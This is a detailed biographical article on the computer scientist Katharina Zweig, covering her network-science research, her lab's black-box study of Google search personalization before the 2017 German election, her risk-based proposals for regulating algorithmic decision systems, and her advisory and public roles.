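# Katharina Zweig: from biochemistry and network science to algorithmic accountability

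## How did a biochemist come to study algorithms?

Katharina A. Zweig is a German computer scientist who heads the Algorithm Accountability Lab at RPTU Kaiserslautern-Landau, a university in south-western Germany. She is one of the country's best-known public voices on artificial intelligence, writing popular books and advising parliament and ministries. She studies software that scores or classifies people, a subject she came to through biochemistry and the mathematics of networks.

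### Tübingen, Budapest, Heidelberg

According to her university page, Zweig studied biochemistry at the University of Tübingen from April 1996 to July 2001 and took up bioinformatics alongside it in October 1998. In January 2003, before finishing the second degree, she began a doctorate in computer science in Michael Kaufmann's parallel computing group. She completed the bioinformatics diploma in September 2006 and the doctorate in July 2007. During those years she published as K. A. Lehmann, which Heidelberg University's library catalogue lists as her earlier name. One of her papers from that period, written with Kaufmann, won a best-paper award in 2005 at GECCO, a conference on evolutionary computation.

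The field she had joined, the study of complex networks, was young. A complex network represents a system as nodes, which may stand for people, proteins or web pages, joined by links. In 1998 Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz had published a model of "small worlds", networks in which most links are local but a few random links across the network create a short chain between almost any two nodes.

Zweig's thesis, *On Local Behavior and Global Structures in the Evolution of Complex Networks* (2007), began from there. She defined the small-world effect and worked out how many random links, at most, it takes to produce it. Then she asked whether real networks contain the random part that the model requires, and how large it is. To find out, she developed a method for extracting a "backbone", a tree of links that reaches every node without closing a loop. She also found an unplanned use for the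 backbone, which yields a set of loops that can be combined to form every other loop in the network. In many real networks the total weight of this set stays within the order of *m* log *n*, for *n* nodes and *m* links, and the efficiency of certain algorithms depends on that weight. In her last project, shortsighted, selfish agents built a network by following a local rule, and she measured how long they took to reach a given global shape. In one simple example, changing the rule slightly, without making it more complicated, cut the expected time from exponential to polynomial.

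After some months as a postdoc with Kaufmann, Zweig moved to Eötvös Loránd University (ELTE) in Budapest, where she worked among physicists from April 2008 to August 2009 on a fellowship from the Leopoldina, Germany's national academy of sciences. One result of the stay was *What makes a phase transition?* (Zweig, Palla and Vicsek, 2010), which examined a term that computer scientists had borrowed from physics. The paper looked at random 3-SAT, a standard hard problem. One writes down *m* random conditions on *n* true-or-false variables, each involving three of the variables, and asks whether any assignment of values meets them all. With few conditions per variable, the answer is nearly always yes. At a ratio *m*/*n* a little above 4, it changes within a narrow band to nearly always no, and solving programs need the most time around the same ratio. Many researchers therefore spoke of a phase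 transition, like the freezing of water.

Zweig and her colleagues counted solutions. A random condition rules out one of the eight value combinations of its three variables, so any given assignment satisfies it with probability 7/8. With n variables and m conditions, the average number of solutions should therefore be 2ⁿ(7/8)ᵐ, and their simulations followed this formula surprisingly closely. At a ratio of 4.15 conditions per variable, roughly where they placed the flip, a problem with 100 variables still has about a million solutions on average. The average falls to one only at 5.19. It stays high because some problems have enormous numbers of solutions, although many have none. These counts don't change abruptly at the threshold, and the team could build toy models that jump in a similar way without any interacting parts. The flip may therefore be just a sharp threshold, and the comparison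 with freezing water misleading. They left open the possibility that 3-SAT has other kinds of phase transitions, and their simulations stopped at 200 variables, whereas the physicists' theory concerns infinitely many.

Zweig led a junior research group at Heidelberg from September 2009 to April 2012, where she studied networks of people. In *One Plus One Makes Three (for Social Networks)*, Horvát, Hanselmann and colleagues (2012), with Zweig as last author, asked whether a platform such as Facebook can work out which non-members know each other. New members often upload their address books, which show the platform which non-members they know.

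The team had no such data, so they simulated it. They took the Facebook friendship networks of students at five American universities, declared some of the students non-members, and hid the links between them. Then they trained a standard learning program on four of the universities and had it predict the hidden links at the fifth. The program used only the structure of the network, such as how many member friends two non-members shared. According to Heidelberg University's press release, *What Online Social Networks May Know about Non-members* (2012), it could predict 40 percent of the relationships between non-members, about twenty times better than guessing. This figure covers only pairs of non-members with at least one member acquaintance in common, and it means that if the program names as many pairs as there are true acquaintances, 40 percent of the named pairs are right. The "non-members"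 were also Facebook users, so the result may not carry over if people who stay away from a platform have differently shaped circles of friends. Horvát and colleagues found no sign of such a difference in two earlier surveys, but neither survey had measured sociability directly.

In the release, Zweig said society must agree on how far anyone may use relational data about people who never consented to it. By the time the release appeared, at the end of April 2012, she had left Heidelberg for a professorship at the Technical University of Kaiserslautern, now RPTU.

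### Sixty ways to be important

Since the start of her doctorate, Zweig had struggled with how to choose among centrality measures. A centrality measure is a formula that ranks the nodes of a network by importance, in one of many possible senses, and Zweig puts the number of such formulas at about 60. She worked on the chapters about them after the computer scientist Ulrik Brandes invited her to contribute to a textbook on network analysis that he was editing with Thomas Erlebach. Zweig (2016) recalls in *Network Analysis Literacy* that the number of measures kept growing because someone would try the existing ones on a new data set, find that none matched intuition, and propose another that did. This gave a doctoral student no guidance on which measure to use in a given case.

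Linton Freeman had tried to organize the published measures of centrality in 1979. Steve Borgatti and Martin Everett recount in *A Graph-theoretic perspective on centrality* that he reduced them to three basic ideas: degree (how many links a node has), closeness (how near it is to all the others) and betweenness (how often it lies on the shortest path between two others). All three pick out the hub of a star-shaped network, but they can disagree on networks of other shapes.

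Take seven people. A, B and C all know each other, and so do E, F and G. D knows only C and E and is the sole connection between the two triangles. By number of links, C and E lead with three each, and D has two, no more than A. By betweenness D leads, because each of the three people on one side needs D to reach each of the three on the other, which makes nine pairs. C stands between A or B and the four people beyond, which makes eight, and the same goes for E. (Some versions of betweenness also count the pairs in which a node is itself an endpoint. As Mark Newman points out in *A measure of betweenness centrality*, this only adds a constant, so the ranking stays the same.)

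Zweig had been missing a way to decide whether C or D matters most. She found it in an early online version of *Centrality and network flow* (2005), by the social network scholar Borgatti, and calls the discovery a "revelation". Borgatti argued that every centrality measure rests on a tacit assumption about what moves through the network and how. He sorted flows by the routes they can take, from shortest paths only to unrestricted walks, and by how they spread. A parcel leaves one person when it reaches the next, whereas a rumour stays with everyone who passes it on. A centrality measure then predicts how often, or how soon, something reaches each node, and it is fully valid only for the flow its formula assumes. For other flows it gives the "wrong" answer. Borgatti added that the most popular measures do not suit most of the flows that researchers usually care about.

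D deserves first place if every pair of people exchanges parcels equally often and each parcel travels by the shortest route, because D then forwards more parcels than anyone else. If a banknote circulates instead, and each holder spends it on an acquaintance picked at random, then in the long run C and E each hold it 3/16 of the time and D only 2/16. These shares are proportional to their numbers of links, so the number of links is the right measure here. It is also the right measure for the first evening of a flu, when C can infect three people directly and D can infect two.

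"Flu" by itself is still too vague, though, because one has to settle the question before choosing the formula. A doctor who has a single dose of vaccine and wants to limit the whole outbreak should give it to D. If D is immune, an infection that starts with any of the other six and spreads as far as it can will reach three people. If C is immune instead, it will reach 3.3 on average, because D, E, F and G remain connected.

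Betweenness rests on assumptions that its users seldom notice. Zweig discussed them in a December 2017 lecture that shares its title with her book, *Network Analysis Literacy* (2017). The measure assumes that only shortest paths count, that goods move from hand to hand and probably cannot be split, and that all pairs communicate with the same intensity. A pair at distance *d* also adds *d* − 1 to the total of all betweenness values, so the most distant pairs contribute the most. In the network of seven, the four pairs at the far ends (A or B with F or G) account for 12 of the 25 points. If people send parcels only to those at most two steps away, which is the more plausible guess in many social settings, C and E overtake D.

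| What one counts | A, B, F, G | C, E | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links, or people infected on the first evening | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Share of time holding the banknote | 2/16 | 3/16 | 2/16 |
| Pairs whose parcels pass through, all pairs trading | 0 | 8 | 9 |
| The same, only pairs at most two steps apart trading | 0 | 2 | 1 |

### From networks to decisions about people

While Zweig was in Budapest, she and her former supervisor, Kaufmann, already considered a network's structure crucial for the processes on top of it, as they wrote in *Modeling and Designing Real–World Networks*. In 2009, Carter Butts published "Revisiting the Foundations of Network Analysis" in *Science*, an article Zweig describes as eye-opening. Butts warned that the field's rapid growth created a risk of misapplied methods and misread results. Such results can have political consequences. For example, network analysts had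 advised politicians on whom to look after first in the spread of HIV.

She spent about ten years extending Borgatti's point about centrality to other network measures, and Springer published the result, *Network Analysis Literacy*, in October 2016. Her hypothesis is that any measure based on distances or walks through a network can be interpreted only if it matches the process of interest. Distances must be calculated in a way that fits that process, and the walks counted must be ones the process can actually take. The same rule applies to collecting the data and deciding what counts as a link. She uses "network analysis literacy" to mean knowing when to apply which measure so that the result is meaningful for the system under study.

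Zweig explains the need for a matching process partly from her own career. In her account, most projects come either from scientists who have a lot of data but know little about the methods, or from designers of methods who go looking for data. She belonged to the first group as a biochemist and joined the second as a designer of algorithms. There she saw that even the most beautiful method doesn't help if it doesn't match the data and the question. Borgatti, who wrote the foreword to her book, complained that physical and social scientists alike plug in network concepts in a "mindless" way, and that hundreds of papers repeat whatever the first one assumed about betweenness. He also called the book quirky and unsystematic, and Zweig calls it far from complete. Some researchers look for universal features shared by networks of every kind, and she accepts that they can use a measure simply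 to describe structure. She considers the matching process necessary when someone uses the measure to answer a question about a particular system.

The book ends with a chapter on ethics, which discusses the Wegman report's use of a co-authorship network to discredit a climate scientist. In the 2017 lecture Zweig added SKYNET, an American intelligence program for identifying terrorist couriers, whose top-ranked "courier" was a prominent Al Jazeera journalist. She also showed that merely counting links can mislead. She and her student Sude Tavassoli had compared airports across the route networks of four airlines, in which Manchester had 1, 12, 5 and 5 connections. Manchester's combined score is 1 using the minimum, 5.75 using the average and 12 using the maximum, and the analyst must also decide how to adjust for the different sizes of the networks. Depending on these choices, Manchester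 ranked third most central or third least central among the nine airports common to all four networks. In a larger comparison, one node fell by 100 places out of 127. Such differences are more serious when the ranking is of suspects rather than airports.

SKYNET is both a piece of network research and an algorithmic decision-making (ADM) system, which is software that scores or classifies people or cases and so makes or informs a decision about them. In her lecture, Zweig named others that might follow, such as credit scores based on Facebook data and hiring based on social media behaviour. Her analysis of betweenness applies to them fairly directly. She had argued that two models must fit before anyone may call a node important. The real traffic must resemble the flow in the formula, and the user must take "important" to mean "used most often". With a credit score, likewise, the past data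 must resemble today's applicants, and the software must compute what the bank means by "reliable". The parallel is not exact, because Borgatti could match formulas to flows in a table, while people disagree about what a score for reliability or dangerousness should measure. The subject needed a wider name partly because of that disagreement.

Zweig describes the step as extending the book's approach to data science in general, and from there to algorithm accountability, the study of who must answer for an ADM system's results and how to check its quality and fairness. Kaiserslautern had hired her in 2012 as a network scientist, and she went on to design a degree programme in socioinformatics, the study of how software and society affect each other. The imprint of the 2016 book still gives her group's name as "Graph Theory and Analysis of Complex Networks". In 2017 she renamed it the Algorithm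 Accountability Lab, because its questions now included how to measure the fairness of ADM systems, monitor them from outside and best regulate them. Some short biographies give the mistaken impression that she took over a lab of that name in 2012. Her profile on the website of Trademas, a current project on explainable AI, still gives her special focus as "whether what is actually computed matches with how people talk about it", a description that would also suit the Budapest paper.

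## What has the Algorithm Accountability Lab found, and who did the work with her?

In 2017, the year Zweig's group became the Algorithm Accountability Lab, she and two doctoral students, Tobias Krafft and Michael Gamer, tried to find out whether Google's search engine gave German voters different news depending on who they were. They tested it from the outside, because only people at Google can read the code that ranks its results. Krafft, the study's first author, later drafted a proposal for regulating ADM systems with Zweig and wrote his doctorate on tests of this kind. The lab's staff page now lists him as a former member and Gamer as a doctoral student.

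### A plug-in for the 2017 election

The worry behind the study came from the internet activist Eli Pariser. In 2011 he showed screenshots of two friends' considerably different Google results for "Egypt" and argued that software that learns people's preferences would enclose them each in a "filter bubble" of agreeable news. In *What did you see?*, Krafft, Gamer and Zweig (2018) broke this idea into four conditions. The software has to select content for each person individually, the selections have to overlap very little, the content has to be political and sharply one-sided, and the people must rarely use other sources. If there is little personalization, the other three conditions hardly matter. The team knew of no earlier measurement on a large group of users. A journalist writing in *Slate* had asked five people to search for the same topics, and their results were very similar.

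Two screenshots of search results can't show why the results differ, so Krafft and colleagues separated personalization from regionalization. They define personalization as Google using a user's profile, or the clicks of similar users, to pick pages that user has never clicked. Regionalization means that everyone searching from the same area gets the same local pages. Because of regionalization, a voter in Hamburg and one in Munich may see different results even if Google knows nothing about their politics.

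The study was a black-box test, which checks a system using only its inputs and outputs. The outputs came from data donation, in which volunteers let software send researchers the results that a platform shows them. Six of Germany's state media authorities commissioned the project, with the organization AlgorithmWatch as a partner. Volunteers installed a plug-in for Chrome or Firefox. Every four hours, if the browser was open, the plug-in searched Google and Google News for the names of seven parties and nine leading politicians, and sent the first page of results to the project's server. The team published the plug-in's source code, so anyone could check what it did.

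People installed the plug-in 4,384 times. After cleaning, the data held more than 8 million records from more than 1,500 donors, covering the five weeks before the federal election of 24 September 2017. Each record was one link in a list of search results. For the main comparison, the team counted how many links two donors' lists shared when both had searched for the same name at the same time. They left out the "top stories", the news items that Google often places above the ordinary results.

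### How much the results differed

Searches for politicians returned mostly the same links for nearly everyone. A list had about nine links, and two donors shared between 7.2 and 8.1 of them on average, depending on the politician. For eight of the nine politicians, between 27 and 45 percent of all pairs received exactly the same links. For Alexander Gauland of the right-wing AfD, only 9 percent did. The team found no social media accounts for him, and more varied news reports seem to have taken the places that links to such accounts would have filled.

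Searches for parties differed more. For the CDU and the Greens, fewer than 1 percent of pairs saw identical links. This measure is strict, since a single local page is enough to make two lists different. It also counts pairs rather than people. If 5 out of 100 donors receive one list, another 6 receive a second, and everyone else gets a list of their own, only 25 of the 4,950 possible pairs match, or about 0.5 percent, although 11 people share their list with somebody.

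The average number of links that two donors did not share is more informative. Krafft and colleagues called it the "scope for personalization" because it includes every difference between two lists, whatever the cause. For the parties, they then removed pages whose addresses clearly named a place, such as a local branch's website, and counted again.

| Search term | Links per list | Shared by two donors | Not shared | Not shared, without regional pages |
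|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine politicians (range) | 9.0–9.2 | 7.2–8.1 | 1.1–1.9 | not calculated |
| Greens | 9.2 | 6.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| SPD | 9.0 | 6.3 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| FDP | 8.4 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| CDU | 8.9 | 5.4 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| Die Linke | 8.0 | 4.7 | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| AfD | 9.0 | 7.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| CSU | 9.0 | 5.3 | 3.7 | 3.4 |

For the Greens, geography explains about two of the three links that donors did not share. It explains almost nothing for the AfD, which had only six web domains of its own in the results. The SPD had more than 1,000, most of them run by local branches. The CSU campaigns only in Bavaria, so hardly any of its local pages could appear without donors there. The team suspected that few Bavarians were donating data because the state's summer holidays covered most of the period. The remaining differences seemed to come from news reports, and Krafft and colleagues recommended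 a closer look at the reports' content.

Google News results were even more uniform. Two donors shared 17 or 18 of the 20 results for every politician, and about as many for every party except the Greens.

Averages can hide a small group in a bubble, so the team also looked for lists that resembled few others. Most of the unusual clusters for the Greens and Die Linke were regional. Others came from people whom Google apparently treated as speakers of another language. A donor near Paris who searched for "AfD" got results for the party and for French organizations with the same initials, and a search for "CSU" brought up Colorado State University. The team could produce similar lists by changing the language setting in a Google account, and they considered that setting the most likely explanation. The foreign pages they checked by hand came from Wikipedia or from outlets such as *The Guardian*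 and *Le Figaro*, and did not give those users a drastically different picture of politics.

Krafft and colleagues concluded that Google's algorithm was not creating isolated filter bubbles. The evidence supports this well for the 16 searches and five weeks studied. A difference of one or two links out of nine leaves little room for such bubbles, and some of that difference probably came from language and other causes. However, counting different links misses any personalization of the order of links, which matters because users pay most attention to the top of the page. Even among pairs with identical links, in most cases fewer than half had them in the same order.

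The donors were volunteers, many of whom had heard of the project through the news magazine *Spiegel Online*, and people with unusual political profiles may not have taken part. The team answered that English speakers in several countries had received very similar lists, although their profiles were unlikely to be similar. This argument is reasonable, but it rests on comparing 25 lists for one name at one moment.

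Because of a fault, the plug-in's first Firefox version gave all users the same identification number. The team could not follow those donors individually over time and discarded their data, which made up 34 percent of the links from Google's ordinary search and 41 percent of those from Google News. The loss made the sample smaller, but it would distort the results only if early Firefox users received different results from everyone else. A later cleaning step may matter more. The team kept only lists in which more than half of the websites were German, which removed many of the lists that differed most from the rest. The averages in the table therefore describe people to whom Google showed mostly German pages. The plug-in also affected what it measured, at least slightly. Google's statistics showed a jump in searches for the less famous politicians Dietmar Bartsch and Katrin Göring-Eckardt.

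Uniform results can still be slanted. At noon on 24 August, all 245 donors whose browsers searched for Gauland received the same top story from the investigative outlet Correctiv. When personalization is low, a single choice by the search engine's operator reaches every user. Krafft and colleagues explicitly set aside the possibility that an operator might show all its users the same slanted selection.

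In a 2023 study in *Nature*, Ronald Robertson and colleagues followed American users around the 2018 and 2020 elections and found that the news sources people chose to visit matched their party more closely than those in their Google results. They measured something different in a different country, but their findings also make the search algorithm an unlikely main cause of political isolation. Neither study settles the question for social media. In 2021 the DataSkop project used data donation to examine YouTube before the next German election. According to FH Potsdam's website, it collected results from people logged in to their own accounts, which most earlier research had not done.

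### What an outsider can and cannot learn

Besides testing Google, Krafft's team wanted to prove that society can monitor such a system at low cost and without its owner's help. In *Wie Gesellschaft algorithmischen Entscheidungen auf den Zahn fühlen kann* ("How society can probe algorithmic decisions"), Krafft and Zweig discuss the data donation alongside software that predicts whether offenders will commit another crime. To test a search engine, researchers compare what different people see. To test the prediction software, they can compare its forecasts with what the offenders later did and calculate whether it errs more often for one group than for another. They don't need the program code in either case.

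They may need it to find out why something happened. On 28 August 2017, one donor's search for Göring-Eckardt brought up three top stories just after midnight and none four hours later. Krafft and colleagues could rule out a browser setting as the general explanation, since donors who got no top stories for one name did get them for others, but they could not find the actual cause. The team could also produce foreign-language lists like those in their data by changing the language setting, but this doesn't prove that the setting caused the original ones.

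Krafft wrote his doctoral thesis on this problem under Zweig's supervision, and the university accepted it in October 2024. *Black-Box Analysis of Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems* (2024) is meant for people who suspect that a system does harm but aren't computer scientists, such as patient advocates, consumer groups and regulators. It gives them a step-by-step model for planning an investigation based on the access they have. Krafft developed the model over several studies in different fields, including one on whether medical advertisements target people who are especially susceptible to them. He concluded that black-box analysis alone cannot overcome some of its limits. He called for stronger rights for the people whose data a system uses, as well as interfaces for researchers to collect results and legal certainty when they do so. He also wanted continuous monitoring in place of one-off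 studies.

Krafft had ties to business well before he finished. On the title slide of *Meinungsforschung zwischen Ethik und Algorithmen*, a talk about opinion research, Krafft (2019) listed both the university and a company called Trusted AI GmbH as affiliations. The slide does not show who founded the company, and whether Zweig co-founded it remains unconfirmed.

Another of Zweig's doctoral students, Marc Hauer, approached accountability from the developers' side. The Algorithm Accountability Lab's *Dissertations* page lists his 2024 thesis as *Accountability of AI-based Algorithmic Decision Making Systems – from theory to software engineering practice*. Developers can record which data they used and what they tested, whereas an outsider has to reconstruct this from results.

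### Matching the rules to the harm

It would be wasteful to investigate every recommendation on a shopping site as thoroughly as a program used in court. The data donation study already proposed a graded approach. Krafft and colleagues argued that a company should not face demands to disclose more about its software if an outside test finds little personalization. If the test finds a lot, and the groups of users are fairly isolated from each other, they recommended that researchers also examine the content.

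In January 2019 Krafft and Zweig offered a more general version to the Federation of German Consumer Organisations. Their proposal, *Transparenz und Nachvollziehbarkeit algorithmenbasierter Entscheidungsprozesse* (Transparency and Traceability of Algorithm-Based Decision Processes), is based on the idea that a system should face stricter rules the more harm it can do and the less people can avoid it. Zweig's slides from the same month, *Black-Box-Analyse-Methoden*, present these as the two axes of a "risk matrix". One axis is the depth of the possible harm. The other combines the number of providers, how easily people can switch between them, whether they can contest a decision and whether a human review is available.

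An online shop's system for suggesting shoes sits in the corner of the matrix where hardly any supervision is necessary, because a bad suggestion wastes only a few seconds of the customer's time and there are plenty of other shops. Software that predicts reoffending belongs near the opposite corner, because a wrong prediction may keep someone in prison and the defendant cannot switch to a court with a better program. It moves back a little towards the first corner because the defendant may be able to appeal and the judge may disregard the score.

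How far back is hard to say, which is a weakness of the scheme. Its second axis adds up four factors that can conflict, and a human review may be mostly a formality. The axis's strength is easier to see with credit scores. If ten banks use ten different programs, an applicant whom one bank rejects by mistake can try the next. But if all ten buy their scores from the same company, the applicant will meet the same mistake at every bank. The second situation calls for much stricter control, even if the software is identical in both.

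The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sorts systems differently. It bans some practices, imposes extensive duties on "high-risk" systems, requires certain others, such as chatbots, to be transparent, and leaves most of the rest alone. Slides from a 2026 webinar by the legal publisher LexisNexis divide the high-risk systems into two kinds. Some are products that the EU already regulates, or safety components of such products. The others work in a "sensitive context", where the law presumes a high risk. Providers can rebut that presumption but must still register the system. The EU has postponed the deadlines for high-risk systems, and the slides give the new deadlines as 2027 and 2028.

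The Act and the matrix give the same result in the two clear cases. Shoe recommendations are not on the Act's list of sensitive contexts, while software that assesses the risk of reoffending for law enforcement is, and the Act bans predictions of crime based solely on profiling. The Act and the matrix differ on credit scores. The Act treats a program that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk however many alternatives the applicant has. Avoidability does matter when the European Commission considers adding a new use to the list, because it must take into account whether people can reasonably opt out of the result. With a fixed list, a company can know its duties in advance. The matrix would follow the actual danger more closely, but somebody would have to assess each system and reassess it whenever the market changed.

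The lab also tried to estimate the Act's practical effects. The bibliography *Tobias D. Krafft* lists its *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act* under 2023, a year before the final text, so the estimate concerns a draft. This affects any count of high-risk systems, because the Commission's original 2021 proposal did not let providers rebut the presumption of high risk.

No scheme of this kind defines what a fair or good decision is. Zweig worked on that question with the political scientist Georg Wenzelburger and the philosopher Karen Joisten in the Fair & Good ADM project, which ended in December 2020. According to RPTU's *Research projects*, the project looked for democratic processes for arriving at such definitions.

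### Do explanations help?

Many proposals for controlling ADM systems rely on a person to check the machine's result, and whether that person can do so is partly a question for psychology. From 2018 to 2023 Zweig headed a project with Anja Achtziger, a social and economic psychologist at Zeppelin University in Friedrichshafen, called "Deciding by, about and with Algorithmic Decision Making Systems" and funded by the Volkswagen Foundation. In their current project, Trademas, they are examining whether explainable AI methods, which are supposed to show why a system reached its result, can achieve what people expect of them.

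That can fail because the explanation misrepresents the system, or because it is accurate but doesn't help the person who reads it. The second problem calls for experiments with people, and the Trademas team includes an economist, Dmitrii Galkin, who studies how people's behaviour changes when they receive such explanations. The lab also draws what it calls effect networks. According to the lab's page *Hier finden Sie Ressourcen aus der Gruppe unter CC-BY Lizenz*, a solid arrow from one variable to another means "the more of the first, the more of the second", and a dotted arrow means "the less of the first, the more of the second". Other lines show which actors want to increase or decrease a variable. One diagram deals with an assessment process that uses explainable AI. The notation makes it easy to write down an unwelcome possibility, for instance that a caseworker who reads more convincing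 explanations trusts the software more and checks fewer of its decisions.

Alexander Wilhelm, a doctoral student who came to the lab through the socioinformatics programme, has worked with Zweig on the first problem. In a 2024 paper they showed that a simplified stand-in model meant to make an opaque system understandable can fail to reveal that the system discriminates. A rejected applicant could then receive a clear and plausible explanation that leaves out the real reason.

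## Which public roles has she held, and what were her awards for?

People need to understand both the software and the office that uses it to notice when an explanation hides discrimination. Zweig's degree programme in socioinformatics, accredited in 2013 and the only one of its kind in Germany, trains such people. Its students study how technology and society affect each other and learn to take responsibility for the use of digital technologies, according to RPTU's *Awarding of the Federal Cross of Merit to Prof. Dr. Zweig*.

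A made-up case shows why that needs a subject of its own. A job centre buys a program that predicts which unemployed people will soon find work. Caseworkers send the people with high scores to the best courses. The courses help them find work, so the next year's figures seem to confirm the scores. A programmer who checks only the code and the error rate will find nothing wrong, because the fault lies in the feedback loop between the program and the office. The lab's effect networks are one way to represent such a loop.

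In 2017, Zweig won the Ars legendi Faculty Prize in Engineering and Computer Science, a German prize for university teaching, for the design of the degree programme. She may no longer run it. Her speakers' agency still presents her as head of the programme, but on her university page she describes that role in the past tense.

### AlgorithmWatch

Authorities and companies were using ADM systems long before the first socioinformatics students could graduate. In 2016 Zweig co-founded AlgorithmWatch, an initiative to examine socially important ADM systems and explain them to the public. Her co-founders were Lorenz Matzat, a data journalist and software entrepreneur; Matthias Spielkamp, who published the online magazine iRights.info; and Lorena Jaume-Palasí, who also sat on the Spanish government's expert panel on AI and big data.

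The founders began with a short manifesto. They argued that ADM is never neutral and that its creators, who include more people than the software's designer, are responsible for its results. On this view, a bank that buys a scoring program can't pass all the blame for a wrong score to the company that wrote it. They also argued that democratic societies have a duty to make such systems intelligible through a mix of technology, regulation and oversight bodies.

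Zweig and her co-founders received the 2018 Theodor Heuss Medal for setting up AlgorithmWatch. A foundation named after West Germany's first president awards the medal for civic engagement.

Zweig stayed at her university and worked with AlgorithmWatch from there, most visibly on the 2017 data donation. The initiative became a non-profit company, and AlgorithmWatch names Matzat and Spielkamp as the people who ran it. The organization now comments regularly on German legislation. *Schriftliche Stellungnahme* (Sombetzki, 2026), written for a March 2026 hearing of the Bundestag's digital committee, gives its view of the government's bill to implement the EU's AI Act.

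### Prizes for papers and for talking to the public

Two of Zweig's research prizes were for work that continued the network studies of her early career. In 2015 a symposium on chip design run by the engineers' association IEEE gave a best-paper award to a paper on a custom computing system for finding similarities in complex networks, which she had built with Norbert Wehn's group. In 2017 the European Network Intelligence Conference honoured a paper by Mareike Bockholt and Zweig on "process-driven" betweenness measures, which turned her earlier criticism of betweenness into a method. She was also a Junior Fellow of the German Informatics Society from 2013 to 2018.

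Her first prize for communication came in 2014, when she was named a "Digitaler Kopf" (digital mind) during the government's Year of Science on the digital society. In 2016 the research programme "Algorithms for Big Data" gave her its outreach award for outstanding work with the public.

In 2019 Zweig received the Communicator Award, a €50,000 prize from the German Research Foundation, Germany's main funder of academic research, and the Stifterverband, an association through which companies and foundations support science. According to London Speaker Bureau's *Prof. Dr. Katharina Anna Zweig*, she received it for her committed and varied communication about the ethical, political and social implications of algorithms and their use. Her first popular book came out that autumn, after the award, so the jury was judging her lectures, interviews and public projects such as the data donation. That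 study is a good example of this work because more than a thousand people took part in the research as well as hearing about its result.

### Advising ministries

Zweig first worked for the federal government in November 2014, when she joined the research ministry's advisory board on innovation and technology analysis, a programme that studies the opportunities and risks of new technologies. In April 2018 she joined Plattform Lernende Systeme, a network of about 200 experts on machine learning that the same ministry had started in 2017. In October 2018 she joined the committee that coordinates the justice and consumer ministry's network for consumer research.

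Zweig's contribution to the Plattform's work is partly visible in *Kritikalität von KI-Systemen in ihren jeweiligen Anwendungskontexten* (2021), by Heesen, Müller-Quade, Wrobel and colleagues. Zweig was one of its 13 authors, and Krafft was a guest author. The paper examined how the European Commission's draft of the AI Act sorted systems by risk. It proposed judging how critical a system is on nearly the same two axes, harm and avoidability, as Krafft and Zweig's 2019 proposal, which its bibliography includes. The 2019 proposal was not the only influence, since the group also knew other schemes, including the one from the government's Data Ethics Commission.

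Heesen and colleagues considered the draft's approach a good guide, but not sufficient. Because nobody can foresee all the damage a system may do, especially if it keeps learning while in use, they wanted quick and easy complaint procedures in addition to advance classification. One co-author, Detlef Houdeau of the chip maker Infineon, went further and advised against any automatic decisions where a single provider has a monopoly and wrong judgements could add up to great harm.

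At the end of 2020, Zweig and Andreas Dengel of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence became "AI ambassadors" of Rhineland-Palatinate, the state in which Kaiserslautern lies. The post was part of an AI agenda for which the state had planned about €18 million in additional project money. The role seems to have been mainly representative. In Landtag Rheinland-Pfalz's *KI-Agenda in Rheinland-Pfalz* (2022), the science ministry answered a Green member's questions. It reported about €3 million for groups of junior researchers and €750,000 for two project offices, but no budget or particular tasks for the ambassadors. When the member asked whether the agenda took account of ethics and discrimination, the minister cited a congress on trust in AI with more than 650 participants and did not mention Zweig's research on fairness.

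She belongs to the OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures. The OECD is an organization of mostly wealthy countries that advises governments on policy. Its profile *Katharina Zweig* doesn't give a starting date or describe her part in the group's work.

### The Enquete Commission

Her most prominent advisory post was on the Enquete Commission on AI, a temporary body of 19 Bundestag members and 19 outside experts that studied the subject from September 2018 to October 2020. It was set up to recommend how lawmakers could use AI's opportunities for society and limit its risks. When she was appointed, Zweig praised the members' range of expertise, according to Wiley Industry News' *Computer scientist at the University of Kaiserslautern in the Enquete Commission* (2018). She wanted Germany to stay innovative and create attractive jobs while keeping its social and human choices open.

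The parliamentary groups nominated the experts, and Zweig's nomination came from Die Linke, the Left party. This does not make her a member or supporter of the party. The liberal FDP proposed her fellow expert Aljoscha Burchardt although he belonged to no party, as he explained in an interview published by FIfF, a German association of computer scientists concerned with peace and social responsibility.

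Six project groups did most of the detailed work. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Besetzung der Projektgruppen der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz* (2020) lists Zweig as a deputy member of two, one on AI and the state and the other on AI and the media. The media group covered social media, the forming of opinions and democracy, which fit her recent work measuring what Google showed to voters. Die Linke gave its full seat in every group to a member of parliament, so her deputy role is little indication of her standing.

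The commission held 94 meetings, including project group meetings, and published a report of about 800 pages on 28 October 2020. In a question printed by the Deutscher Bundestag (2020) that March, some members of parliament urged the government to act on recommendations as they emerged rather than wait for the final report, so that nobody could create a fait accompli against the public interest in the meantime.

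The commission's main recommendation on ADM systems was to match the rules to the risk. Schröder and Röspel (2020), two commission members, reproduce the passage in excerpts they compiled for trade unionists. The commission wanted Germany to press for a uniform EU strategy with suitable certification, approval procedures and voluntary commitments. It warned against treating all AI as suspect and wanted to limit binding requirements to high-risk uses. It also said that demands for transparency should depend on how critical a system is in each case.

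The commission's legal analysis of public administration was more precise. The German constitution gives people the right to challenge a state decision in court. If the law leaves an official some discretion, judges must be able to see the considerations behind the decision. They cannot see these in a neural network, so the commission ruled out such systems for discretionary decisions as long as they remain opaque. Existing law allowed full automation only where a statute expressly provided for it and fixed the result in advance. A program might therefore be allowed to grant a benefit that every applicant below a certain income must receive, but it could not decide whether someone's circumstances amount to "hardship" if the law leaves that to an official's judgement.

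Many real systems fall between these cases, because the software only advises and a caseworker signs. The commission found no specific legislation for such systems. It argued that whether the state needs a statute depends on how far the advice limits the caseworker's freedom to decide. The more regularly caseworkers follow the recommendation, the more it becomes a burden on the citizen in itself, and the state needs a law to impose such a burden. Answering the constitutional question therefore requires an experiment on how caseworkers respond to the advice. Zweig and Achtziger's project on deciding with ADM systems, which began in the same year as the commission, dealt with this kind of behaviour.

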